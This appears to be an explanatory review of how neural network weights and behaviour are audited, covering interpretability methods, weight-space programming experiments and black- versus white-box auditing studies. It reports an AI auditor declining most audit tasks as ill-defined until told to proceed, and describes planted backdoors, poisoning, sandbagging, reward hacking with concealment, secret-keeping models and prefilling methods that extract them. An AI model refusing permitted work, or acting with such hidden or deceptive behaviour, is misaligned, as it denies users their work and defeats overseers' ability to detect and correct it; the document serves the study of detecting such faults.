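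Engineers can force a GPU to add in a fixed order, which usually slows training, but this makes training repeatable only on that type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), networks trained on two types of GPU can be about equally accurate overall and still give very different answers to individual questions. An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer lied about the data or used different hardware.

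*Verde* (2025) removes this ambiguity with a library that performs the basic operations in the same order on any hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a complete training run, with a tool for auditing any single step on ordinary computers. In principle, an auditor who has the weights from before a step and the examples used in it can repeat the correction and compare the new weights bit for bit.

Checking a random selection of steps would reveal a developer who often departed from the published procedure, but would probably miss one who did so once. An auditor who repeats 300 steps of a 100,000-step run has a 0.3% chance of including a single step that was tampered with. Because each check can run on ordinary hardware, many people could divide the steps between them and cover the whole run. If every step matches, the weights came from the published data and code, though they would still reflect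 any faults in that data.

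## What a neural network's weights reveal

A hash can show which weights a model has, and repeating the training may show where they came from, but neither shows what the model does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read every number in it and record every step of its calculations, yet usually can't tell what rule it follows or whether the rule has an exception like the one for device 3141592653.

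### Weights as an executable

People often compare a model's weights to an executable, and its training data and code to source code, and in some respects they are right. Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour for every possible input. An executable does the same for an ordinary program. Users can run either without knowing how it was made, and either can contain behaviour that its makers never mentioned. Like source code, the training data and code show where the behaviour came from. For example, if a network that calculates doses gives tenfold doses on one device, someone with the training records can look up which hospital reported such doses.

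Unlike the source code of a conventional program, a neural network's training code does not contain the rules the network learns. In a conventional program, the line `return 2 * weight_kg;` is a dosing rule, and the compiler preserves it. The training code for a dose network specifies only how to measure errors and adjust the network's weights. The training examples don't specify a dosing rule either. A thousand records of patients who received 2 mg per kilogram fit that rule, but they also fit rules that differ from it only for patients heavier than any in the records. The network learns one of these rules, and in general nobody can tell which by reading the code and data.

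This also makes reverse engineering harder, because the weights were not compiled from a specification that an analyst could recover. The network may have no accurate description much shorter than the weights.

Developers repair a program by editing its source code and recompiling it, but they usually adapt a released model by training its weights further, without the original data. The GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. By that definition, weights are arguably source code too, which is one reason people disagree about what "open-source AI" means.

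### A network with seven numbers

A very small network shows how a rule can be hidden in plain sight. This one takes a body weight *w* in kilograms and has two intermediate units:

*h*₁ = max(0, 0.8*w* + 0)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5*w* − 40)

dose = 2.5*h*₁ − 4*h*₂ + 0

For a 70 kg patient, *h*₁ is 56 and *h*₂ is 0, so the dose is 140 mg. For a 100 kg patient, *h*₁ is 80 and *h*₂ is 10, so the dose is 200 − 40 = 160 mg.

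To find the rule, an analyst has to work out when each unit becomes active. The second stays at zero until 0.5*w* exceeds 40, which happens at 80 kg. Below that weight, the dose is 2.5 × 0.8*w* = 2*w*. Above it, the dose is

2*w* − 4(0.5*w* − 40) = 160

The network therefore gives 2 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 160 mg. An engineer would state this rule using the numbers 2, 80 and 160, none of which is among the seven weights. Other weights would give the same doses. For example, changing 0.8 to 4 and 2.5 to 0.5 keeps their product at 2, so every patient gets the same dose as before.

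The weights also don't show why the dose stops rising. A doctor may have set a safe maximum, or the training records may have come from a hospital whose pumps couldn't deliver more than 160 mg. In the second case, the network's doses may be too low for heavy patients. To find out, the analyst would have to check the records or ask the people who collected them.

This kind of algebra soon becomes impractical. In the dose network with 64 intermediate units and 2,241 weights, the dose for any one device number follows a line with up to 64 bends as body weight increases. There are 4.3 billion device numbers, and each can have its own line. An analyst could calculate any one line exactly but would still have to find the one that is ten times too steep. A large language model has billions of weights, and its input can be thousands of words long.

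### Open-weight and open-source models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer doesn't have to publish the data, but must describe all of it and say where others can get whatever is public or for sale.

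Most open-weight models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI. Meta, for example, called its Llama models open source but did not release their training data. Its licence also forbade some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta rejected the OSI's definition and argued that there is no single one.

Others consider the definition too lenient. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to study and change software, said in October 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data was free too. The OSI argues that developers may lawfully train on some data they cannot lawfully publish, such as medical records. A stricter definition would exclude every model trained on such data.

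For someone trying to verify a model, the critics have the better argument. A description such as "dose records from 40 hospitals" can be accurate even if a saboteur changed one of the records. Rebuilding the system doesn't solve this, because retraining normally gives different weights. A substantially equivalent model could lack the fault the assessor is looking for. Whether the law should force a hospital to publish patients' records for this purpose is a separate question.

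The Olmo models from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, are among the most open. For Olmo 3, released in 2025, Ai2 published the weights, the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. Researchers needed those saved versions to compare how well Olmo recognised tests at successive stages. Nobody can read all of the training data, which contains roughly six trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading five tokens per second without a break would need about 38,000 years. But anyone can search the data for a particular phrase, which they can't do with weights.

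### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Interpretability researchers usually study a network while it runs, because its activations on a given input are easier to interpret than the weights alone. Linear probes, like those used to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, need little enough computation to run routinely. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their work on probes had informed the probes that help detect misuse of its Gemini models. They also found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones.

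Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know what they are looking for. They can train one to detect questions about explosives, but not to detect a backdoor whose trigger and effect nobody has thought of.

Examining a network unit by unit to see what each one responds to seldom works on large models. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* ("OpenAI opens the black box") explains that ordinary training splits even simple concepts between many units, while a single unit can represent several unrelated things. Researchers call the latter superposition.

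A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these mixtures. It converts the activations **h** into a much longer list of numbers **f**, called features, and then calculates an approximation **ĥ** of the original activations from them. In simplified form, training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

where the features are never negative. The first term is the error of the approximation. The second makes active features costly, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

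In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in a large model and that changing those features can change the model's behaviour.

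It did not show that the features account for everything the model does. The approximations captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations at the layer studied, and the rest could contain hidden behaviour. Practical results have also been mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on such features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team made this line of research a lower priority.

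Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another between input and output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then used them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore not reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

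Each trace explains only one input, and the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Interpreting the results also takes a lot of human work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) suggests giving the repetitive parts to AI agents. It notes that J-Lens, a newer Anthropic method, produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes.

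OpenAI has tried training a model to be easier to read from the start. An ordinary network connects each unit to every unit in the neighbouring layers, but OpenAI's experimental "weight-sparse transformer" lacks most of these connections. t3n reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated it to be at best as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 model. An assessor can't use this approach on a model that somebody else has already trained.

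### What counts as validating an explanation

An explanation that fits the cases it was based on may still be wrong. An analyst who sees the seven-number network calculate doses for patients of 50, 60 and 70 kg might conclude that it gives 2 mg per kilogram. That rule fits all three cases but predicts 200 mg for a 100 kg patient, and the network gives 160 mg. Researchers therefore have to state what an explanation predicts for inputs they did not use to find it, then test those predictions.

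Researchers can also change part of the network. If the second unit imposes the maximum, changing its outgoing weight from −4 to 0 should raise the 100 kg patient's dose to 200 mg and leave the 70 kg patient's at 140 mg, and it does both. Replacing Texas with California was a test of the same kind. Such tests provide stronger evidence than a correlation, though in a large model the change can have side effects that the researchers don't notice.

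Finally, a method should not report learned behaviour in a network that has learned nothing. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of both trained networks and ten untrained ones, and it recognised all ten of the untrained ones.

In another experiment, Kundu trained three pairs of small language models. One model in each pair was trained to answer correctly, and the other was "sycophantic", meaning that it repeated whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to pick the sycophantic model and say where in the network the difference lay. It picked correctly in all six attempts using the weights alone, and in all six when it could also see the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly each part of the network draws on each word of the input. Its explanations of where the difference lay were not confirmed.

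Kundu then used 200 new prompts to test the parts that Claude had named. All the parts it named after seeing the attention patterns focused far more on the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. None of the parts it named from the weights alone passed this test. Kundu notes that Claude's explanations for those parts were about what they copy into the answer, which an attention test cannot confirm. Kundu did not try disabling them. So Claude chose the right model from the weights, but nobody knows whether its reason was right.

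Testing an explanation on a sample has the same limits as testing a program. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's output for 200 random inputs, it could still be wrong for up to about 1.5% of such inputs by the rule of three, and a trigger can be far rarer than that. The algebra for the seven-number network covers every body weight, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a whole large language model.

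### GPT-6 Astra and weight-space programming

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read and write neural network weights directly, which they called "weight-space programming". In the simplest experiments, they printed a small network's weights as text and asked Astra what the network had been trained to do. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It correctly identified the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three others drew (circles, squares or triangles).

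Astra could also repair networks. One network controlled a simulated car that drove into a ramp and got stuck. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In another experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

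Other researchers began repeating the work within days. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, spent three days on it and used the original game networks. Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on mostly new networks, with more attempts and with grading rules written in advance.

| Task | Astra, original study | Astra, Goworek and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Kundu |
|---|---|---|---|
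| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 20 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 15 |
| Name the language of the training text | 6 of 6 | – | 5 of 15 |
| Pick the sycophantic model from weights alone | 0 of 4 | – | 6 of 6 |
| Pick it after seeing attention patterns | 3 of 3 | – | 6 of 6 |

The differences between the columns don't show which model is better, because the networks and the information supplied differed. In the sycophancy test, for example, Kundu gave Claude the small models' vocabulary, but Astra may not have had it.

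Kundu also reproduced the mathematics result and explained how a small change could have such a large effect. Before the repair, Qwen repeated itself until it reached the length limit in about 93% of its answers, but every answer it finished was correct. The repair therefore let the model use an ability it already had. When Takehi's team and Kundu tried the same on a model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself, neither found an edit that improved it.

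The two successful repairs worked differently. Astra removed a pattern that two of the model's internal layers produced. Claude adjusted the output, making the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. It also made word choice more random, which alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Claude's repair reached 58.1%, and Astra's reached 48.1%. A successful repair is weak evidence that the editor understood the cause, since very different edits can remove the same symptom.

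Claude's repair of a network that could not drive a simulated car up a hill supports this. In all five attempts, the repair worked in at least 99.9% of test runs. But Claude had written a textbook rule, "push in the direction of motion", into a few units and made it override the rest of the network, rather than correcting what the network had learned.

Repairs also vary from one attempt to the next. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B for mathematics three times from the same starting point, and the score rose by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights, while the worst changed over a million. In 6 of the study's 16 editing attempts across various tasks and two model sizes, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement.

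### Familiar datasets, heatmaps and tools

Some correct interpretations of a network's weights may come more from the interpreter's general knowledge than from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with networks of about 125,000 weights that classify pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised those trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in CIFAR-10's usual order and mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. It was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted.

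Claude did worse on less familiar material. It identified CIFAR-10 as the training data of three networks that had been trained on pictures of fast food. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as an animal classifier and labelled its output for trees "frog". Ahmed tested Claude without tools, mostly once per condition, so these results don't show that Astra makes the same mistakes.

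Kundu found similar patterns in Claude's answers. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts on three language networks, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. In another experiment, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to networks for four control tasks so that all had the same shape. This shape happened to match that of a well-known moon-landing task, and Claude named that task in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude was right in all 7 answers that mentioned unused inputs or padding and wrong in the other 21.

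However, when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights of the game networks, both Astra's and Claude's performance fell to chance, so the two models must have been using some information in the weights, not just prior knowledge.

A person can also read much of what a network's weights reveal. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, showed that a few lines of code can turn the first layer of a network trained on a game into a heatmap. The games use a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt specifies which inputs represent the player, obstacles and rewards. If an object never appears on a square during training, training doesn't adjust the corresponding weights, and they stay small. The large weights therefore show where objects appeared. In the heatmap for Breakout, the paddle is visible as a row along the bottom.

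Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that the original study had not used. Astra reconstructed the layouts reliably, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, which it named correctly in all three attempts. It mostly missed how the games worked, which is the kind of detail a safety assessor would most need to know. It wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it did not identify an enemy spaceship as the source of the hazards in another game.

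A third objection is that Takehi and colleagues described Astra as reading weights "natively", but only three of their experiments used raw weights alone, as the software developer Matthew Honnibal pointed out. In every experiment on language models, Astra could run Python code, and in the Qwen repair it could also test its edits. An editor that can test dozens of versions may find a good one by trial and error. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), which compares weight editing with ordinary training, also allows its editors to run the model up to fifty times.

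An assessor would want an AI model to use any tools that help, so tool use matters only when people cite the results as proof that the model understands weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) aims to separate understanding from tool use with 42 tasks in which software records every use of the network and flags forbidden ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74 for reading weights and 0.40 for repairing networks, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 for reading. But when the task was to judge whether a requested repair was possible, the Claude models did about as well as guessing. These scores are minimums, because flagged attempts counted as zero before anyone had reviewed them.

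The benchmark's conclusion that current models can't yet patch language models seems to conflict with the Qwen results, partly because the standards differ. Marasini and colleagues compare the repairs with what ordinary training can achieve, and even a large improvement can fall well short of that.

### Networks that were compiled

The comparison with executables works much better for networks that a language model wrote. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write networks from scratch, including one for Breakout. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a Breakout network, then gave it to two AI models with the game's rules and source code and asked them to translate the network into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks and just moves the paddle to where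 the ball will land.

In this case there was a design to recover, because Astra had planned a strategy and then chosen weights to carry it out. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original study's Breakout network were nonzero, whereas ordinary training gives nearly all weights some small value.

Astra did much worse when it had no simple strategy to translate. Its networks for recognising handwriting correctly identified about 50% of digits, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size. People train networks for tasks like this because nobody can write down good rules for them. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) also reports more success writing new networks than reading or editing trained ones.

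### Searching weights for planted behaviour

Takehi and colleagues suggested that AI models might one day find hidden problems in a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million weights, trained on a sample of Olmo's data. They poisoned some of the models so that a particular keyword made them write gibberish. They then gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text and asked it to say, without using any tools, which was poisoned.

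When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 attempts. When it was added at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, a result that random guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases when that adapter made the model always lie or run a scam, but did no better than chance when the adapter misbehaved only after a trigger.

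Astra never found the trigger or correctly described the malicious behaviour. In its 10 successes, it noticed that some rarely used tokens showed signs of training in only one of the two models. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Astra also knew that exactly one model in each pair was bad. A hospital that downloads a single model has no clean version to compare it with and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

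The keyword would have been far easier to find in the training data, where it appeared in plain text, followed by gibberish each time. An attacker could make the weights even less informative, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect even with all the weights.

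## Experiments on black-box and white-box audits of models

An auditor with all of a model's weights may still miss a backdoor, so a developer can reasonably ask why auditors need the weights. Researchers and professional auditors have argued about this since early 2024. Researchers have also run experiments in which they plant a fault in a model, give auditors different tools or access, and count how often the auditors find it.

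### Five objections to black-box audits

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading AI systems were mostly black-box. Casper and colleagues compared this to judging software without reading or changing its source code, and raised five objections:

1. An AI system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses are unreliable for finding backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other failures that typical tests miss.
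2. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot gives only harmless answers, they can't tell whether the model is harmless or a filter is blocking the rest.
3. The results depend on which questions the auditors choose. A developer who knows the questions can change the answers to them without fixing the flaw.
4. Explanations inferred from outputs are often wrong, and language models' own accounts of their reasoning tend not to match it.
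5. Auditors learn little about how to repair a fault. The developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may leave the underlying problem in place. Researchers have almost completely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples.

White-box access helps most clearly in the search for bad inputs. Suppose an image classifier takes in 150,528 numbers, for 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the output, all in one pass backwards through the network. An auditor without them has to change the numbers one at a time:

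∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*f*(**x** + *h***e**ᵢ) − *f*(**x**))/*h*

Here **e**ᵢ means that only number *i* changes, by a small amount *h*. One step of the search takes 150,529 queries. Casper and colleagues therefore describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. White-box attacks have a smaller advantage on language models, because a word can't change by a small amount.

An auditor with the weights can also change the values inside the network directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. The hand-built dose network calculates 2*w* + max(0, 18*w* − 6000*m*), where *m* counts the wrong digits in the device number. For a 70 kg patient, the second term is zero on every device but one, so on the other devices the gradient of the dose contains no information about the trigger. But if the auditor raises that term from 0 to 1,260, the dose jumps from 140 mg to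 1,400 mg, which the auditor would then need to explain. In a trained network, such an attack can raise false alarms, because the auditor may force values that no real input would produce.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might check whether a model tailors its answers to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only supply examples in which it doesn't seem to. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for tailoring its answers. The logic is sound, but a capable model probably encodes most of what users tell it, so auditors will rarely find that this information is missing from the activations.

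Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access. If a developer trained a model on judgements from an unrepresentative group of people, auditors who know this can test for that group's biases. To reduce the risk of leaks, they propose interfaces that run an auditor's white-box tests without releasing the weights, or visits to the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditors had.

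### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, criticised the five objections to black-box auditing in a blog post, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter because she uses all the historical data she can get from the company being audited, and so sees how the system treated actual people.

O'Neil agrees that black-box audits don't show which component failed, how the system reasons or how to repair it, but says none of this is an auditor's job. She thinks an audit should establish whether the system is harming people, for example by treating black patients worse than others. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care about its reasoning. She also says that auditors who are paid to make repairs have a conflict of interest, because they may look only for problems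 they can fix.

The two sides mostly want to verify different claims. O'Neil wants to know how a system in use has treated groups of people, and the records of its decisions are the best sample for that. Casper and colleagues also want to know whether any input could cause harm, including inputs that nobody has yet sent. Past records don't cover those inputs. For example, a hospital's dose records would show no errors if it had never used device 3141592653. A model that is about to be released has no past records at all.

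O'Neil also has more than black-box access, because she has details of a system's deployment that an auditor who could only send queries would lack. Casper and colleagues count such details as outside-the-box information, so her practice supports part of their conclusion.

O'Neil's claim that reasoning doesn't matter holds only while new cases resemble old ones. A system may treat two groups equally for a reason that no longer applies when the population changes. When a reader raised a similar worry, she replied that every system needs constant monitoring because "things change in weird ways". Monitoring is sensible, but it detects harm only after it has begun.

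*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and points out that this access lets auditors try cases that haven't happened yet. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games with human teams. In one, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to hide this. Three of the four teams discovered this objective. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool or kind of access contributed.

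The other game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was about models that deliberately do badly on ability tests. The auditors did not know which models were doing this or how their makers had trained them. They were also not allowed to compare the suspect models with each other or work out which original models the suspects came from, because an outside evaluator would normally have just one untrusted model. The auditors could compare each suspect only with a weaker model they knew to be harmless.

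Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is plausible because a capable model that answers badly on purpose can give the same answers as a weak one.

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI models as auditors.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods directly. They fine-tuned open-weight models to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

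- The "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- The "User Gender" model answers personal questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.
- The "Secret Side Constraint" model follows an extra instruction in an encoded part of the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't say what the instruction is.

A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret from one of the audited model's answers and the output of a given method. The most effective methods used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the audited model's answer and lets the model continue. For example, the auditor asks for the secret and starts the answer with "My secret is:". In another version, the audited model writes the user's next message, since its training in secrecy may apply only when it writes as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than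 90% of the time on the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models.

One of the white-box methods was the logit lens. A language model scores possible next words by multiplying the activations of its last layer by an output matrix **W**. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the activations **h** of an earlier layer:

scores = **W** · norm(**h**)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring words may include ones that later layers suppress.

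In another white-box method, Cywiński and colleagues ranked sparse autoencoder features by their average activation multiplied by log(1/*d*), where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which a feature is active. This lowers the scores of features that are active on most text, which are of little use for learning about this particular model. Using natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 9.2, while one with an average activation of 5 that is active on 80% scores only 1.1.

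When the auditor asked for the secret directly, white-box methods helped on the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its activations during a refusal may not contain the secret. This was especially true of the Taboo model, on which nearly every method failed. Its training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. White-box methods were more useful on ordinary questions that the model had to use the secret to answer.

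The way researchers plant a secret can distort the comparison. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box methods unrealistically effective on Taboo. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated material.

Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese language models that give false or misleading answers on censored topics, rather than models with planted behaviour. Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: having the model continue plain text instead of a chat, giving it a few examples first, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. The first two need only text input and output, but fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that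 trains the model on the auditor's behalf. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was false worked well for detecting lies. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that needed less computation.

### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench covers a wider range of behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, giving each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers show it. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, making 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

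An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. It could always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 attempts per model. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
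| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and collects the responses. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent was able to make the model continue plain text, the agent never tried to do so.

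White-box tools helped on some models. Half the models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Among the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% with a white-box tool. With the stronger training, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The hardest models were those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On these, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

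The agent caused some of these failures. When it steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they did not have, and it wasted time investigating them. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems and their inputs and outputs, but the agent asked only general questions about code. A better agent might have recognised the clue, as Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available even in early 2026.

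The tools also differed in which behaviours they revealed. With chat alone, the agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. When the model was prompted by a helper to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The text a model writes as the user can therefore sometimes reveal what triggers a behaviour, at least if the trigger is something that people would naturally write.

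AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the auditing agent knows it. An auditor that always made ten plausible claims of bad behaviour could score well but be useless in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by a short fine-tuning run may be easier to find than ones that emerge during a model's main training.

### Reading a clinical network or questioning it

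Three studies from November 2026 used stronger AI auditors on much smaller networks, some of which had nothing wrong with them. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan needed a physicist's attention. A written protocol gave four rules for this decision. In some training data, every request that broke one rule also broke another, so the network could learn to ignore the first rule. Other networks learned an outdated threshold or a hidden trigger.

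Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and a network's 433 weights, but couldn't run any code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or had the wrong threshold, but found only one of the three triggers. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a verdict. A simple statistic calculated from the weights also detected the 15 flaws, though Nusrat and Nusrat chose it knowing what to look for.

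In the same study, Claude could also send up to 150 requests to some of the networks without seeing the weights, and it found the ignored rules and the wrong threshold faster this way. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the study's black-box audits as worse than weight reading overall. Both statements could be true, but neither shows how the auditor would have performed if it had been able to calculate.

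Liu and Yang tested black-box and white-box audits of neural networks. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict who would die within a month, and planted relationships in most of the networks. In one, the risk of death began to rise when a made-up laboratory value exceeded 6. GPT-6 Astra audited the networks in three ways: it read the weights without tools, used a calculator that held the weights, or used a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

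Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a planted relationship involving two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of every size it tried, and raised no false alarm in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

Only 12 of the 39 successes came from predictions alone. An auditor with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't exclude a modest advantage from having the weights. However, Astra estimated the strength of each relationship about as accurately without the weights as with them.

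Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. It rated their log-odds of dying 1.6 too low, so a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a risk of about 12%. Astra found this group in all six attempts, three of which used predictions alone. Its approach was to fit a model in which each characteristic contributes separately:

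log-odds ≈ *a* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + …

It then searched for groups whose predictions differed from this sum. Age, sex and occupation each have their own effect, so only the combination stands out. A script that tried combinations in turn found the same group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, mostly on the grounds that they were mathematically ill-defined. When Liu and Yang told it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. An audit may therefore find nothing because of how the request was phrased.

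### Planted flaws in stroke models

For Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, they used records from the International Stroke Trial, a study of 19,435 patients. They trained eight models of four kinds and made three flawed copies of each. If *f*(**x**) is a model's log-odds for patient **x**, a flaw adds some amount *δ*(**x**):

- Underestimated group: *δ* = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, for example women with a particular type of stroke.
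- False step: *δ* = +1 or −1 above some value, such as an age of 69.
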